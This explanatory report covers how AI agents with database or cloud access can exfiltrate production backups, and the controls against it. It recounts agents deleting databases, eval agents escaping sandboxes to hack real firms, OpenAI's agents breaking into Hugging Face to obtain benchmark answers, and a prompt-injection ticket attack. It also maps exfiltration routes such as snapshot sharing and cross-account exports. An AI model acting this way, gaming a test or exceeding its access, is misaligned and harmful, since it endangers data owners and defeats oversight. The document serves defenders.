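# Data exfiltration of production database backups by AI agents, and the controls that prevent it

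## Databases, backups and agents with access to them

A production database holds the current records that a company's product depends on, such as customers, orders, payments and messages. The company could not run without it, so engineers keep backups, which are stored copies they can use to restore the database after a fault. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database client or a cloud provider's interface. Companies now give agents work on or near production databases. An agent that can read a database or open one of its backups can usually also copy it and send the copy elsewhere.

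The US standards institute NIST defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", and OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) repeats that definition. Here it means moving data to any place its owner has not authorised, whatever the intent. An agent that uploads a backup to a public file-sharing site because it needed somewhere to put a large file has exfiltrated the data.

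The running example is an invented firm that keeps a 400 GB database in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system. Every night a scheduled job writes a compressed 100 GB backup to cloud storage. The customer table takes up 2 GB of that backup, so a thief who wants only that table needs to transfer 2 per cent of the data. One of the firm's developers uses a coding agent on a machine with a 1 Gbit/s connection, which at full speed could transfer the whole backup in under 15 minutes.

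### Dumps, snapshots and archived logs

The *Backup and Restore* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual lists three approaches: a dump, a copy of the database's files, and continuous archiving of its log. On a cloud service, a snapshot of the disk usually replaces the file copy. Who makes each kind of backup and where it is stored determine which permission an agent would need to obtain one.

A dump program reads the tables of a running database and writes out their contents. PostgreSQL's own dump program, pg_dump, is an ordinary client. According to the manual page that 2ndQuadrant republishes, it can run from any remote machine that can reach the database and has no special permissions, so the account it uses needs read access to every table it copies. A read-only account can therefore be enough to copy the whole database. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_dump*, the program does not block other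 users of the database while it runs. The output is plain text or a compressed archive, stored wherever the person or agent who ran the program put it. Anyone who can open the file can read the data and rebuild the database on another machine.

A snapshot is a copy of the disk or storage volume that holds a database, and the cloud provider usually makes and keeps it. Amazon's managed database service, RDS, is typical. According to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, each snapshot covers the entire database server, including every database on it. The first snapshot holds all the data, and later ones save only what has changed. RDS takes automated backups by default, as AWS's *Backing up and restoring your Amazon RDS DB instance* notes. It takes snapshots below the level of the database software, and AWS's *Amazon RDS* describes them as independent of the database's native backup tools. Access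 to snapshots therefore depends on permission in the control plane, the provider's management interface, rather than on a database password. AWS's *Backup and recovery for Amazon RDS* explains that a customer with that permission can copy and share snapshots across regions and accounts. The people and programs able to do this may overlap very little with those who hold database accounts. If the example company closed its agent's database account but left it a cloud token with this permission, the agent could still copy and share the snapshots.

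Archived logs are a less familiar kind of backup data. PostgreSQL writes every change to a running log so that it can recover from a crash by replaying recent entries. An administrator can have the server copy each finished log file, normally 16 MB, to other storage, such as another disk or machine. With a full copy of the database's files (the base backup) and an unbroken series of log files, the administrator can restore the database as it stood at any moment since that copy. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* warns that the archive "contains effectively everything in your database" and advises keeping it in a directory that other accounts cannot read. The warning is easy to overlook because small numbered files don't look like they contain customer data.

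### Why a backup is worth more than a query result

A query returns only the requested rows that the account has permission to read. If the example company's agent looks up a customer's last order, it receives a few rows. The nightly backup contains every table, including those that nobody on the agent's project knows about.

A backup can also contain records that have since been deleted from the live database. On RDS, manual snapshots remain after the original database is deleted, and archived logs can be used to restore a database to a point before a record was removed. Customer details that a company erased in March may still be in a snapshot from February. Application databases often contain secrets such as password hashes, session tokens and keys to other services, so someone who obtains one backup may be able to use it to access other systems.

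A live database can reject a query, limit an account to certain rows, and record who read what. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that files usually carry no access rules, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. Anyone who has an unencrypted backup can load it on their own machine and search it for as long as they like, and the company's logs won't record those searches.

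### How an agent gets access, and why companies grant it

An agent normally needs a credential to reach a database or its backups. This is a password, key or token that lets a program act under an account. Often the agent inherits one. A developer's machine usually holds a connection string, which gives the software under development the database's address, an account name and often the password. A coding agent that runs commands in the developer's shell can generally use whatever the developer can use, including pg_dump.

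A more deliberate way to give an agent access is through an MCP server, a program that offers the agent tools, such as database queries, through the Model Context Protocol. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, provides one. Once the developer logs in through a browser and approves the connection, the agent can list tables, run queries, read logs and change the structure of the database with the developer's permissions. Optional settings confine it to one project or run every query as a read-only user. Exasol's *Security and guardrails* describes a set-up in which the MCP server takes the database's address, user name and password from the configuration of the agent's client program. If the agent also has a shell on that machine, it may be able to read the password and connect to the database without going through the MCP server.

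Agents that manage infrastructure hold a cloud token that gives them access to the control plane. If the token has enough permissions, an agent can create, copy and share database snapshots without logging in to the database.

Agents can gain access that nobody meant to give them. Developers leave credentials in code repositories, which coding agents read as part of their work. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident in which an agent on a routine task at a start-up found a key in the code and used it to reach the production database. A review of only the permissions the company had meant to give the agent would have missed that key.

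The reasons for giving agents database access are mostly ordinary. Analysts want answers from live data without writing the queries themselves, and some faults appear only with real records. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that the company at first disputed how researchers had set up the server in a published attack. It then concluded that many people who build software alone with AI tools have no separate test database and develop directly on the production one. Larger organisations also grant access for convenience. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, includes a scenario in which a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment.

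Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions its task needs. NIST's definition of *least privilege* also covers processes acting on behalf of users, which includes agents. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. A developer's account, for example, has broad permissions because the developer does many different jobs, and an agent using that account gets all of those permissions even for a single job.

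Official advice is stricter than common practice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Supabase tells developers not to connect its MCP server to production, but recommends read-only mode for those who must connect to real data. Companies that can follow the strict advice should, since an agent with no path to the data cannot leak it. But many companies want agents for the work this advice rules out, and even in companies that keep agents away from production data, a forgotten key can give an agent access.

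### Theft of a copy and deletion

The best-known accidents with agents and databases are deletions. For example, Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent deleted a start-up's database in nine seconds. Such cases are relevant to exfiltration because a credential that can delete a database often lets its holder copy it too, but they are not evidence that any data left the company.

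Companies need to prepare differently for the theft of a database than for its deletion. When a database is deleted, the product stops working, so everyone notices, and engineers restore a backup if they still have one. A stolen database keeps running as before, so the company may learn of the theft only when somebody offers the data for sale, and restoring a backup does not recover the stolen copy.

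Some protections against deletion do not prevent theft. Supabase wrote in a 2025 post that most people think the biggest risk is that a model will delete or change their data. Read-only mode addresses that risk, but it does not stop a leak, because a leak requires only reading. A second nightly backup in another region makes the example company safer against deletion, but it is also one more copy that could be stolen.

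### Three causes of loss

An agent can send out a copy of a database because it makes a mistake or exceeds its authority during ordinary work, because it follows malicious instructions in text it reads, or because an intruder operates it with stolen credentials. A control that works well against one of these causes may be useless against another.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker, by misreading a vague request or reaching its goal by a route that nobody foresaw. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent that needs realistic test data might copy the production database to an outside server. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data-security products, counts 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved. Agents can also cause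 harm by confusing environments. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported on an agent that destroyed a live database instead of the test one.

Fairly simple measures help a lot against plain mistakes, such as a separate test database, an account with narrow permissions, and a person who approves large exports. The reviewer has a fair chance of seeing what is wrong with a request because nobody is trying to disguise it. Overstepping is harder to contain because a capable agent may look for a way round a barrier. *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, by the database administrator way0utwest (2026), cites agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that broke into outside organisations during tests, and compares them to human hackers who find or guess credentials.

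In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows hostile instructions contained in text it reads. Supabase gives the example of a customer who files a support ticket with instructions to fetch a sensitive table and post its contents as a reply. When a support worker asks an agent to look at the ticket, the agent runs the query with the worker's permissions. The customer, who has no database account, then reads the data in the ticket. The attack requires an agent that can access private data, reads text written by an outsider, and has a way to send the data out.

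The weakness comes from how language models work. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes a visitor's text to a database as a command. Programmers can fix SQL injection properly because database software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so designers should limit what a misdirected agent can do. For the example company, this means assuming that the author of a support ticket might obtain anything the company's agent can read and send.

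An intruder with stolen credentials can run their own agent with their own instructions, so anything the company has told or trained its agent to refuse makes no difference. Approval prompts don't help either, because the intruder would be the one answering them. The controls that still work are outside the agent. They include limits on how long a credential stays valid and what it can access, restrictions on where the network lets data go, and monitoring. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, agents' own keys are vulnerable to theft when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

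Attackers have already used AI agents to steal data. One operator's agents helped compromise 27 organisations (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*), and Spain's data protection agency has reported the country's first breach of this kind (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). Stolen credentials are also plentiful. One AI-assisted campaign took over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days (Fadilpašić, 2026, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*).

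The causes can be hard to tell apart in an investigation. Suppose the example company's logs show the agent's account reading every table at two in the morning. The agent may have misunderstood a task, text in a ticket may have misdirected it, or someone else may be using its key. In each case, the log shows a valid credential being used within its permissions.

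## What recorded cases show

An agent can log in to a database without reading it, or read a few tables without copying the rest. Published accounts of incidents often don't distinguish between these steps. A company deciding what to prevent needs to know which data the agent reached in each case and how much it exfiltrated.

How much data was exfiltrated depends partly on where the agent ran. When a company's own agent queries a database from a developer's machine, the rows stay with the company and its model provider until the agent sends them somewhere else. When an intruder's agent runs the same query from outside, the rows leave as soon as the database returns them, so there is no separate upload to notice.

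### Agents run by intruders

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), written for Sysdig, a company that sells cloud-security software, gives an unusually detailed account of an intrusion on 10 May 2026. An intruder broke into an internet-facing notebook server, where analysts write and run code in a browser, and took two cloud credentials. Those credentials gave access to a stored login key for a bastion, a server that staff pass through to reach internal systems. On the bastion, an agent found a database password in a file and used it to query an internal PostgreSQL database.

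The agent's sessions on the bastion lasted 113 seconds in all, and it issued its database commands in the last 30. It listed the tables, read one called credential, and then read six together: api_key, credential, user, variable, flow and message. It used ordinary queries and did not run pg_dump or touch a snapshot, so locking away every backup would not have protected these tables.

Clark writes in his summary that the agent took the "full contents" of the database, but the commands he prints read only six tables. There may have been others, because the command that listed the tables would have shown only the first 30 lines of output. He gives no count of rows or bytes. Still, the agent did not need a complete dump. It went straight to tables with promising names, and two of the six apparently held keys and credentials that could give access to other systems.

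Clark also does not identify the victim or say whether it was a live company or a decoy that Sysdig had set up to attract intruders. Sysdig recorded every command on the bastion, which is consistent with either a decoy or a customer running its software. If the target was a decoy, nobody lost real data, but the speed of the theft is just as informative.

It is also uncertain whether an agent did this, since a fast script can look similar. As evidence of an agent, Clark cites a stray Chinese comment among the commands, which translates as "See what else we can do", and output formatted for another program to read. The commands also arrived from six network addresses, faster than a person could type them. He concedes that a well-written script could show any one of the formatting signs, and bases his conclusion on finding them together.

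He thinks the agent guessed that a credential table existed, but it had listed the tables eight seconds earlier and could have picked the name from the list. That weakens his argument, but an agent would also choose a table from a list it had just read, so his conclusion still holds. He also says the whole attack took under an hour, but his own timeline runs for nearly 69 minutes. For most of that time, the intruder paused before using the cloud credentials. His figure of under two minutes for the bastion matches the timeline.

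The public record of personal data thefts is thinner. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency disclosed the country's first such breach, which Muncaster reported as a multi-stage data theft by an AI agent. The case carries weight because it comes from a regulator, which has no security product to sell. European law requires companies to notify a regulator of most personal data breaches, so regulators learn of incidents that the victims would never have announced.

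The campaign against 27 organisations that Ofonagoro reported took more than 600,000 credit-card records, which was probably a small amount of data. If each record takes up 200 bytes, enough for a card number, expiry date, name and address, 600,000 records come to 120 MB, about a thousandth of the example company's nightly backup. The company's connection could send 120 MB in roughly a second. An alarm that goes off only for outbound transfers the size of a backup would not have been triggered.

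*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an unsigned wiki entry, also describes one person working at a scale that used to need a team. According to the entry, the attacker used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. For SAT, the country's tax authority, it gives a figure of about 195 million, apparently a count of taxpayer records. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. The entry pairs it with an operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group linked to China used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 targets. An anonymous wiki is a poor source for exact figures, but the entry is a reason to look up Gambit's disclosure.

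### Agents in tests that reached real systems

AI developers measure how well their models can hack by giving them practice targets to break into. In 2026, some of these tests affected real organisations. The agents had no malicious operator, but their testers had told them to attack something, so these cases fall between an ordinary mistake and an intrusion.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search through 141,006 test runs in which the company's model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. In each test, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

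Only one of the three incidents is known to have involved a database of production records. The testers had invented a target company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company, extracted credentials for its applications and infrastructure, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic calls this the most serious impact it found, but reports only that Claude had access to the rows. Claude was running outside the company, so any rows it displayed left the company in the query result. The number displayed, if any, is not public.

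In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, but all of them got in by basic means, which Anthropic says included weak passwords and services that required no password.

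Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is the only rate available from these cases. It is not a sound estimate for a company's coding agent. In the tests, Claude was told to break in and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, so such behaviour may be far rarer in ordinary work. But Claude also started without access to any production systems, and a developer's agent often has that access from the start.

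Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta, too, has said its models hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI's case prompted these disclosures.

### Hugging Face and its two databases

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when the agents got out of the test environment and went looking for the answers. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might host the solutions, and they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into its production systems.

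The attack on Hugging Face was much bigger than the operation Sysdig recorded. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of those actions failed, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

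The published account of what the agents reached changed over the following weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company was still investigating whether customers' data was affected and did not yet know whose agents they were.

Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had obtained test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". Most readers would take that to mean the main database behind the site, with its user accounts and private projects.

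Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's comparison of the two accounts, explains the difference. The agents tried to connect to the main production database, but two network restrictions stopped them: a private link, which keeps a database's traffic off the public internet, and an allowlist of the addresses permitted to connect. They did read another, internal database belonging to the service that processes datasets and answers searches on them.

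Hugging Face's version is more reliable because the company ran both databases, held their logs, and had spent two weeks reconstructing events. OpenAI published its first account two days after noticing suspicious activity on its own network, and called the findings preliminary. It later contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. In its August technical report, OpenAI summarises what the agents accessed as production credentials and "limited internal data". OpenAI's first wording may also have been imprecise rather than wrong, since the internal database was part of a production system.

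The contents of the internal database are less certain. SOC Prime says it held five datasets whose names and contents appeared to relate to the hacking tests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the five datasets separately from the database. If noze is right, the database may have held little more than operational records, such as logs of people's searches.

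Commentators also disagree about whether customers were affected. noze concludes that no customer or partner data was involved. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the five as customer datasets. It also says that on 30 July Hugging Face softened its statement that the datasets contained answers, and now refers only to apparent connections with the tests. The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels, because a file that a user uploads to a platform can count as the user's data or the platform's.

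Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had extracted a database in bulk. According to noze, the finding rests on network flow logs, which record how much data each machine exchanged with which address. Such logs are good evidence against a large theft. If the example company's 100 GB backup went to an unknown address, the transfer would stand out, but a few megabytes of query results could easily pass for normal traffic. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also points out that the finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined.

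The agents certainly took some data. OpenAI says they downloaded four private code repositories, and it had earlier disclosed that they used an account on an outside service to store data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they also read one stored secret containing 136 keys, although Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations on its credential and key stores. The keys were probably a more urgent problem for Hugging Face than the datasets, because it had to replace each key before somebody used it.

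Outsiders have only partly confirmed this account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site at OpenAI, not Hugging Face, studying how the agents behaved. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of events on both networks. The claim that the main database stayed out of reach still depends largely on Hugging Face's logs.

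If that statement is correct, it is the most encouraging detail in any of these cases, because hundreds of agents with stolen credentials and administrator rights over parts of the infrastructure could not open a database that refused connections from where they were. The example company could set up the same restrictions to stop a thief who tried to use the database password from elsewhere. The restrictions would do little about the company's own coding agent, because it runs on a developer's machine that the allowlist has to admit.

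The internal database case shows that data stored outside the main database is also at risk. Companies often copy production records into search indexes, reporting databases and caches, and protect those copies less carefully. An inventory that covered only the example company's 400 GB database and its nightly backup would leave them out.

### Leaks during ordinary work

Agents can publish customer data without an attacker's involvement. On 30 September, Corvin (2026) reported in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories. The images exposed customer records and unreleased features, and some of the firms were in the Fortune 500.

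The average is about 38 images per firm. A screenshot shows at most a few dozen rows, so each firm probably lost a very small part of its customer table. But the images were public, so anyone could copy them. A filter that searches outgoing text for names or card numbers would not detect that data in an image.

If the agents had been working on test databases filled with invented customers, their screenshots would still have exposed the unreleased features, but no real customer's personal details. The risk of such exposure is a stronger argument for separate test data than the usual one about accidental deletion, because a firm cannot undo publication.

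No agent in the cases described so far uploaded an entire backup to an outside service without being told to, though the screenshots come closest. But agents have posted private data in public places, and in a separate case, an agent at the start-up PocketOS had enough access to destroy a production database. An agent with access to a backup would need no new ability to upload it to an outside service.

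The lack of such a case among these is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a company might never find out that its own agent had done this. If it did find out, it would have little reason to publicise it beyond what the law required.

### How well each cause is documented

The screenshots involve the most organisations, with 343 firms compared with 27 in the card-record campaign. The Mexican campaign has the most records, if the wiki's figure of about 195 million is right, followed by the card-record theft. Among the test incidents, only Anthropic's has a count of production records, which is a few hundred rows. These figures measure different things, so adding them would not produce a meaningful total.

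Another reason losses through ordinary mistakes are hard to count is that Cyera's 188 cases include deletions and outages as well as leaks. The cases show that agents cause damage unprompted fairly often, but not how often they leak data.

Recorded cases provide the least evidence for prompt injection. None of the losses above is known to have begun with it, and the attack on Supabase's server was a demonstration by researchers. The danger is still real, because the demonstration worked and investigators could easily mistake a real attack of this kind for agent error, or miss it.

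The record also depends on who publishes. AI developers keep transcripts of their tests and can search them afterwards, which few companies can do for their coding agents. Even so, Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. Security vendors publish the intrusions they catch, partly because the reports advertise their products. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions against estimating how often agents will do this from one unusual test with reduced safeguards, and the same caution applies to estimates from a handful of vendors' reports. The cases show that each kind of loss they describe can happen, and roughly how fast, but not which one the example company should expect first.

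## Listing the routes by which a backup can leave

In the recorded cases, data left as query results, as downloads and as screenshots in public repositories. A control that stops one of these may not stop the others. Before choosing controls, a company needs an inventory with one row for each way a copy of its data could get out. Each row gives the permission an agent would need, the network path the data would take, and the control that could stop or reveal the transfer.

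The example company first lists the copies of its data, including the database itself, nightly backups, snapshots, archived logs, and any search index or reporting database that it fills from them. For each copy, it records every account that can read it and every place that account can write to. These must include programs' accounts, because an agent can often get a program with wider permissions to act for it.

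Suppose the company runs its database on RDS and keeps the nightly backup in Amazon S3, which stores files in containers called buckets. The company's coding agent uses the developer's database account and a cloud token with permission to manage databases. Other cloud providers offer similar functions under other names.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that makes a good checklist. The catalogue lists nine main techniques for exfiltration. A few, such as copying to a USB drive or sending over Bluetooth, hardly matter for an agent that works in the cloud. MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* classes reading a database as collection, a separate category. The distinction is useful because a loss requires both reading and transferring the data, so a company can prevent it by stopping either. The catalogue describes deliberate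 attackers, but an agent that leaks data by mistake uses the same routes.

### The agent reads the tables and uploads them

The agent copies rows from the database to its machine with a dump program or a series of queries, then uploads them to an outside service. It needs an internet connection and a database account with read access. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes a built-in role, pg_read_all_data, that lets an account read every table. An administrator who grants this role to avoid listing tables one by one lets the agent copy every row except those hidden by row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows an account can see.

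The data crosses the network twice, once when it is read from the database and again when it is uploaded. The database can block or log the read, and egress filtering, which restricts outbound connections, can block the upload. Filtering is less useful when the destination is a service the company already uses. MITRE points out that firewall rules may already permit traffic to popular web services. The example company's developers use S3 every day, and a rule that allows all S3 traffic also allows uploads to a stranger's bucket.

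MITRE's *Suspicious Database Access and Dump Activity Across Environments (T1213.006)* (2025) recommends watching for cases where someone who is not an administrator starts a database client, then a file with a dump-like name appears, and the machine connects to an outside address soon afterwards. On a developer's machine, the first event alone is weak evidence because a coding agent may open database clients all day, but the full sequence still warrants an alarm.

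### The agent fetches a stored backup

An agent that can read the backup bucket can copy a backup without a database password. If the company encrypts its backups with its own key, the agent also needs permission to use that key. The file travels from storage to the agent's machine and then to an outside service. This route bypasses the database, so the database's access limits and log don't apply. The storage service can block the read, or record it if the company has switched on logging for individual files.

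The agent might fetch the whole 100 GB backup inside the company, extract the customer table and upload only 2 GB, which would take about 16 seconds at full speed. Someone who watched only outbound traffic would see a fiftieth of the data taken from storage, so the bucket is a better place for the main control than the internet connection. AWS publishes a catalogue of techniques that its incident responders have seen in use, which includes collecting files from S3 and creating snapshots.

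### The database server or cloud service writes an export

An agent can also have another machine send the data. When a company runs its own PostgreSQL server, built-in roles can let an account write files or start programs on it. According to PostgreSQL's manual, these roles bypass the database's permission checks on files and could lead to full administrative control. An agent whose account has one of these roles can send data over the server's network connection instead of its own.

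RDS has an add-on that writes the result of a query straight into an S3 bucket. According to AWS's *Exporting data from an RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance to Amazon S3*, a database administrator has to install it and give the database server a role, a set of cloud permissions that a program can take on. After that, a database account with export privileges can use the add-on without a cloud token, and the server's role determines where the file can go.

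AWS's *Setting up access to an Amazon S3 bucket* strongly advises against a role that covers all storage, because a user could then export to every bucket in the account and to any publicly writable bucket in the same region. AWS also states that the add-on does not support exports to another account. This is hard to reconcile with the warning, since a publicly writable bucket can belong to anyone. Defenders should assume the warning is right and name a single bucket in the role.

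RDS can also export data from a snapshot to an S3 bucket without involving the database server. AWS's *Exporting DB snapshot data to Amazon S3 for Amazon RDS* explains that the export runs in the background, does not slow the live database, and works on every type of snapshot. It can cover the whole snapshot or only chosen tables. The bucket can belong to another AWS account, as long as the bucket is in the same region. This cross-account option is available only through the command line and programming interface, so a reviewer who checks the management website won't see it.

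An agent can start a snapshot export only if it has permission to run the job and use an encryption key. AWS notes in its troubleshooting advice that the agent also needs permission to pass a role to the service. AWS documents a similar export for Aurora, another of its managed database services.

RDS cannot restore a database from the exported Parquet files, but ordinary analysis tools can read them. An inventory limited to files that can restore the database would therefore omit these exports. The export can be slow because RDS restores the entire database before it begins to extract data, so an alarm at the start of the job may leave time to cancel it.

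Google's managed database service can also export a database by running pg_dump on the customer's behalf, according to Google Cloud's *Export and import using SQL dump files*. The user needs permission to start the export, and the database server's own account needs permission to write to the destination bucket. A review that covers only people and agents would miss the server's account.

### A snapshot goes to another cloud account

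An agent shares a snapshot by sending the control plane one short request that adds another account to the list of those allowed to use it. No data moves at that point. AWS's *Sharing a DB snapshot for Amazon RDS* explains that the other account can then copy the snapshot or, if it is unencrypted, restore a database directly from it. AWS warns that any AWS account can restore a database from a public snapshot, though it does not let owners make encrypted snapshots public.

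AWS lists the permissions that its automated procedure for sharing a snapshot requires. The important ones allow copying a snapshot and modifying its attributes. Their names sound like routine maintenance, so an administrator could easily include them in a role for managing backups.

A backup copied to another account at the same cloud provider stays on the provider's network. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) warns that defenders who look for large transfers out of the cloud may not be watching for transfers between accounts at the same provider. The technique is older than AI agents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* cites a July 2018 US indictment concerning the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for incidents in which attackers made backups of cloud machines and moved them to separate accounts.

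MITRE's entry also covers sharing links, which let anyone with the link download a file. If the agent's token allows it to create such a link, a nightly backup can leave storage without passing through the agent's machine.

The best evidence of sharing is in the control plane's audit log. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Snapshot Shared with Another Account* is a ready-made rule that searches CloudTrail, AWS's log of management requests, for successful changes to the list of accounts that may restore a database snapshot. Defenders need to check that such rules use their provider's event names. MITRE's *Snapshot Metadata* (2021) suggests looking for the event CopySnapshot, which is AWS's name for copying a disk snapshot. The RDS equivalent is CopyDBSnapshot, so a rule that looked only for CopySnapshot would miss a copy of the example company's database snapshot.

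### Data leaves in small pieces

An agent can also send data through the services it uses for ordinary work. It might paste rows into a support ticket, commit a file to a code repository or include customer details in a web request. MITRE has entries for exfiltration through code repositories, sites where developers share text, and webhooks, which are web addresses that accept messages from other programs. Another entry covers attackers who split data into pieces small enough to avoid an alarm.

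To leak data this way, an agent needs read access to some rows and any tool that can write where an outsider can read. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, from a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists sending email, editing documents and updating customer records as examples. The tool may be legitimate. In the attack on Supabase's server, the data left in a reply to a support ticket.

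This route is awkward for large amounts of data. Sending the example company's 2 GB customer table in 10-kilobyte ticket comments would take at least 200,000 comments, which somebody would notice. But the most damaging data is often small. The secret that the agents read at Hugging Face contained 136 keys, and a list of that length would fit in one or two comments.

Logs are an easily overlooked route. An agent that prints rows while debugging may leave them in a log that contractors or an outside logging company can read. An intruder's agent may not need a separate channel, because it can send data back over the connection it receives commands on. MITRE lists this as a distinct technique.

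An agent's tools send traffic to permitted services, so a destination filter will usually let it through. A company can do more by not giving one agent both private data and tools that write to outsiders, or by having a person approve each outgoing message. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* notes that an attacker who learns which tools an agent has may discover ways to get data out. The defender can go through the same list first and add to the inventory each tool that can write.

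### Why a firewall round the agent misses exports and shared snapshots

A firewall around the agent can check only the traffic that passes through it. When a cloud service writes an export or another account copies a snapshot, the agent's machine sends a request of perhaps a few hundred bytes, and the data itself doesn't pass through the firewall. The request goes to the provider's control plane, which an agent that manages infrastructure must be able to reach. Even if the example company blocked its agent from every other address, the agent could still share a snapshot of the full 400 GB database.

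A firewall may not cover all the traffic that starts near an agent. GitHub turns on a firewall by default for its coding agent, Copilot. The firewall applies to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not to MCP servers or to programs that run while the agent's environment is being set up. If an MCP server holds the database password, the firewall therefore does not limit where that server connects. GitHub also says that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall.

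Exports and shared snapshots need controls that the cloud provider applies when it receives the request. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes such rules, which apply across all of a company's accounts. One rule can restrict the company's users and roles to resources the company owns. This should block an export to an outsider's bucket, because the service writes the file under one of the company's roles. The company still has to make exceptions for AWS services that act on its behalf, and a careless exception could allow the export.

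Sharing a snapshot is harder to block with a general rule because a trusted account is changing a resource the company owns. It is safer not to give the agent permission to share snapshots at all. AWS offers another type of rule that keeps outside accounts away from a company's resources, but it does not cover every service, so the company should check whether it covers database snapshots before relying on it.

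### The inventory for the example company

The completed table has six rows because query exports and snapshot exports need different permissions.

| Route | Permission needed | Path of the data | What can stop it | What can reveal it | MITRE category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads tables and uploads them | Read access through the developer's database account | Database to agent's machine to internet | Narrower database account; egress filtering | Database log; network log | Exfiltration Over Web Service |
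| Agent fetches the nightly backup | Read access to the bucket, and use of its key if encrypted | Storage to agent's machine to internet | Bucket permissions; egress filtering | Storage access log; network log | Exfiltration Over Web Service |
| Database server exports a query result | Database account with export privileges, and a storage role on the server | Database server to a bucket | Server role limited to one bucket | Database log; storage access log | Transfer Data to Cloud Account, if the bucket is outside the company |
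| RDS exports a snapshot | Cloud token that can start an export, pass a role and use a key | RDS to a bucket in the same region | No export permission for the agent; rule against outside buckets | CloudTrail | Transfer Data to Cloud Account, if the bucket is outside the company |
| Another account receives a snapshot | Cloud token that can modify or copy snapshots | Between accounts, inside AWS | No sharing permission for the agent | CloudTrail | Transfer Data to Cloud Account |
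| Data leaves in small pieces | Read access to some rows, and a tool that writes where outsiders can read | Agent or MCP server to a permitted service | Separate agents for private data and outside messages; human approval | Log of tool calls; history of the ticket or repository | Exfiltration to Code Repository; Exfiltration Over Webhook; Data Transfer Size Limits |

### What reviewers find missing

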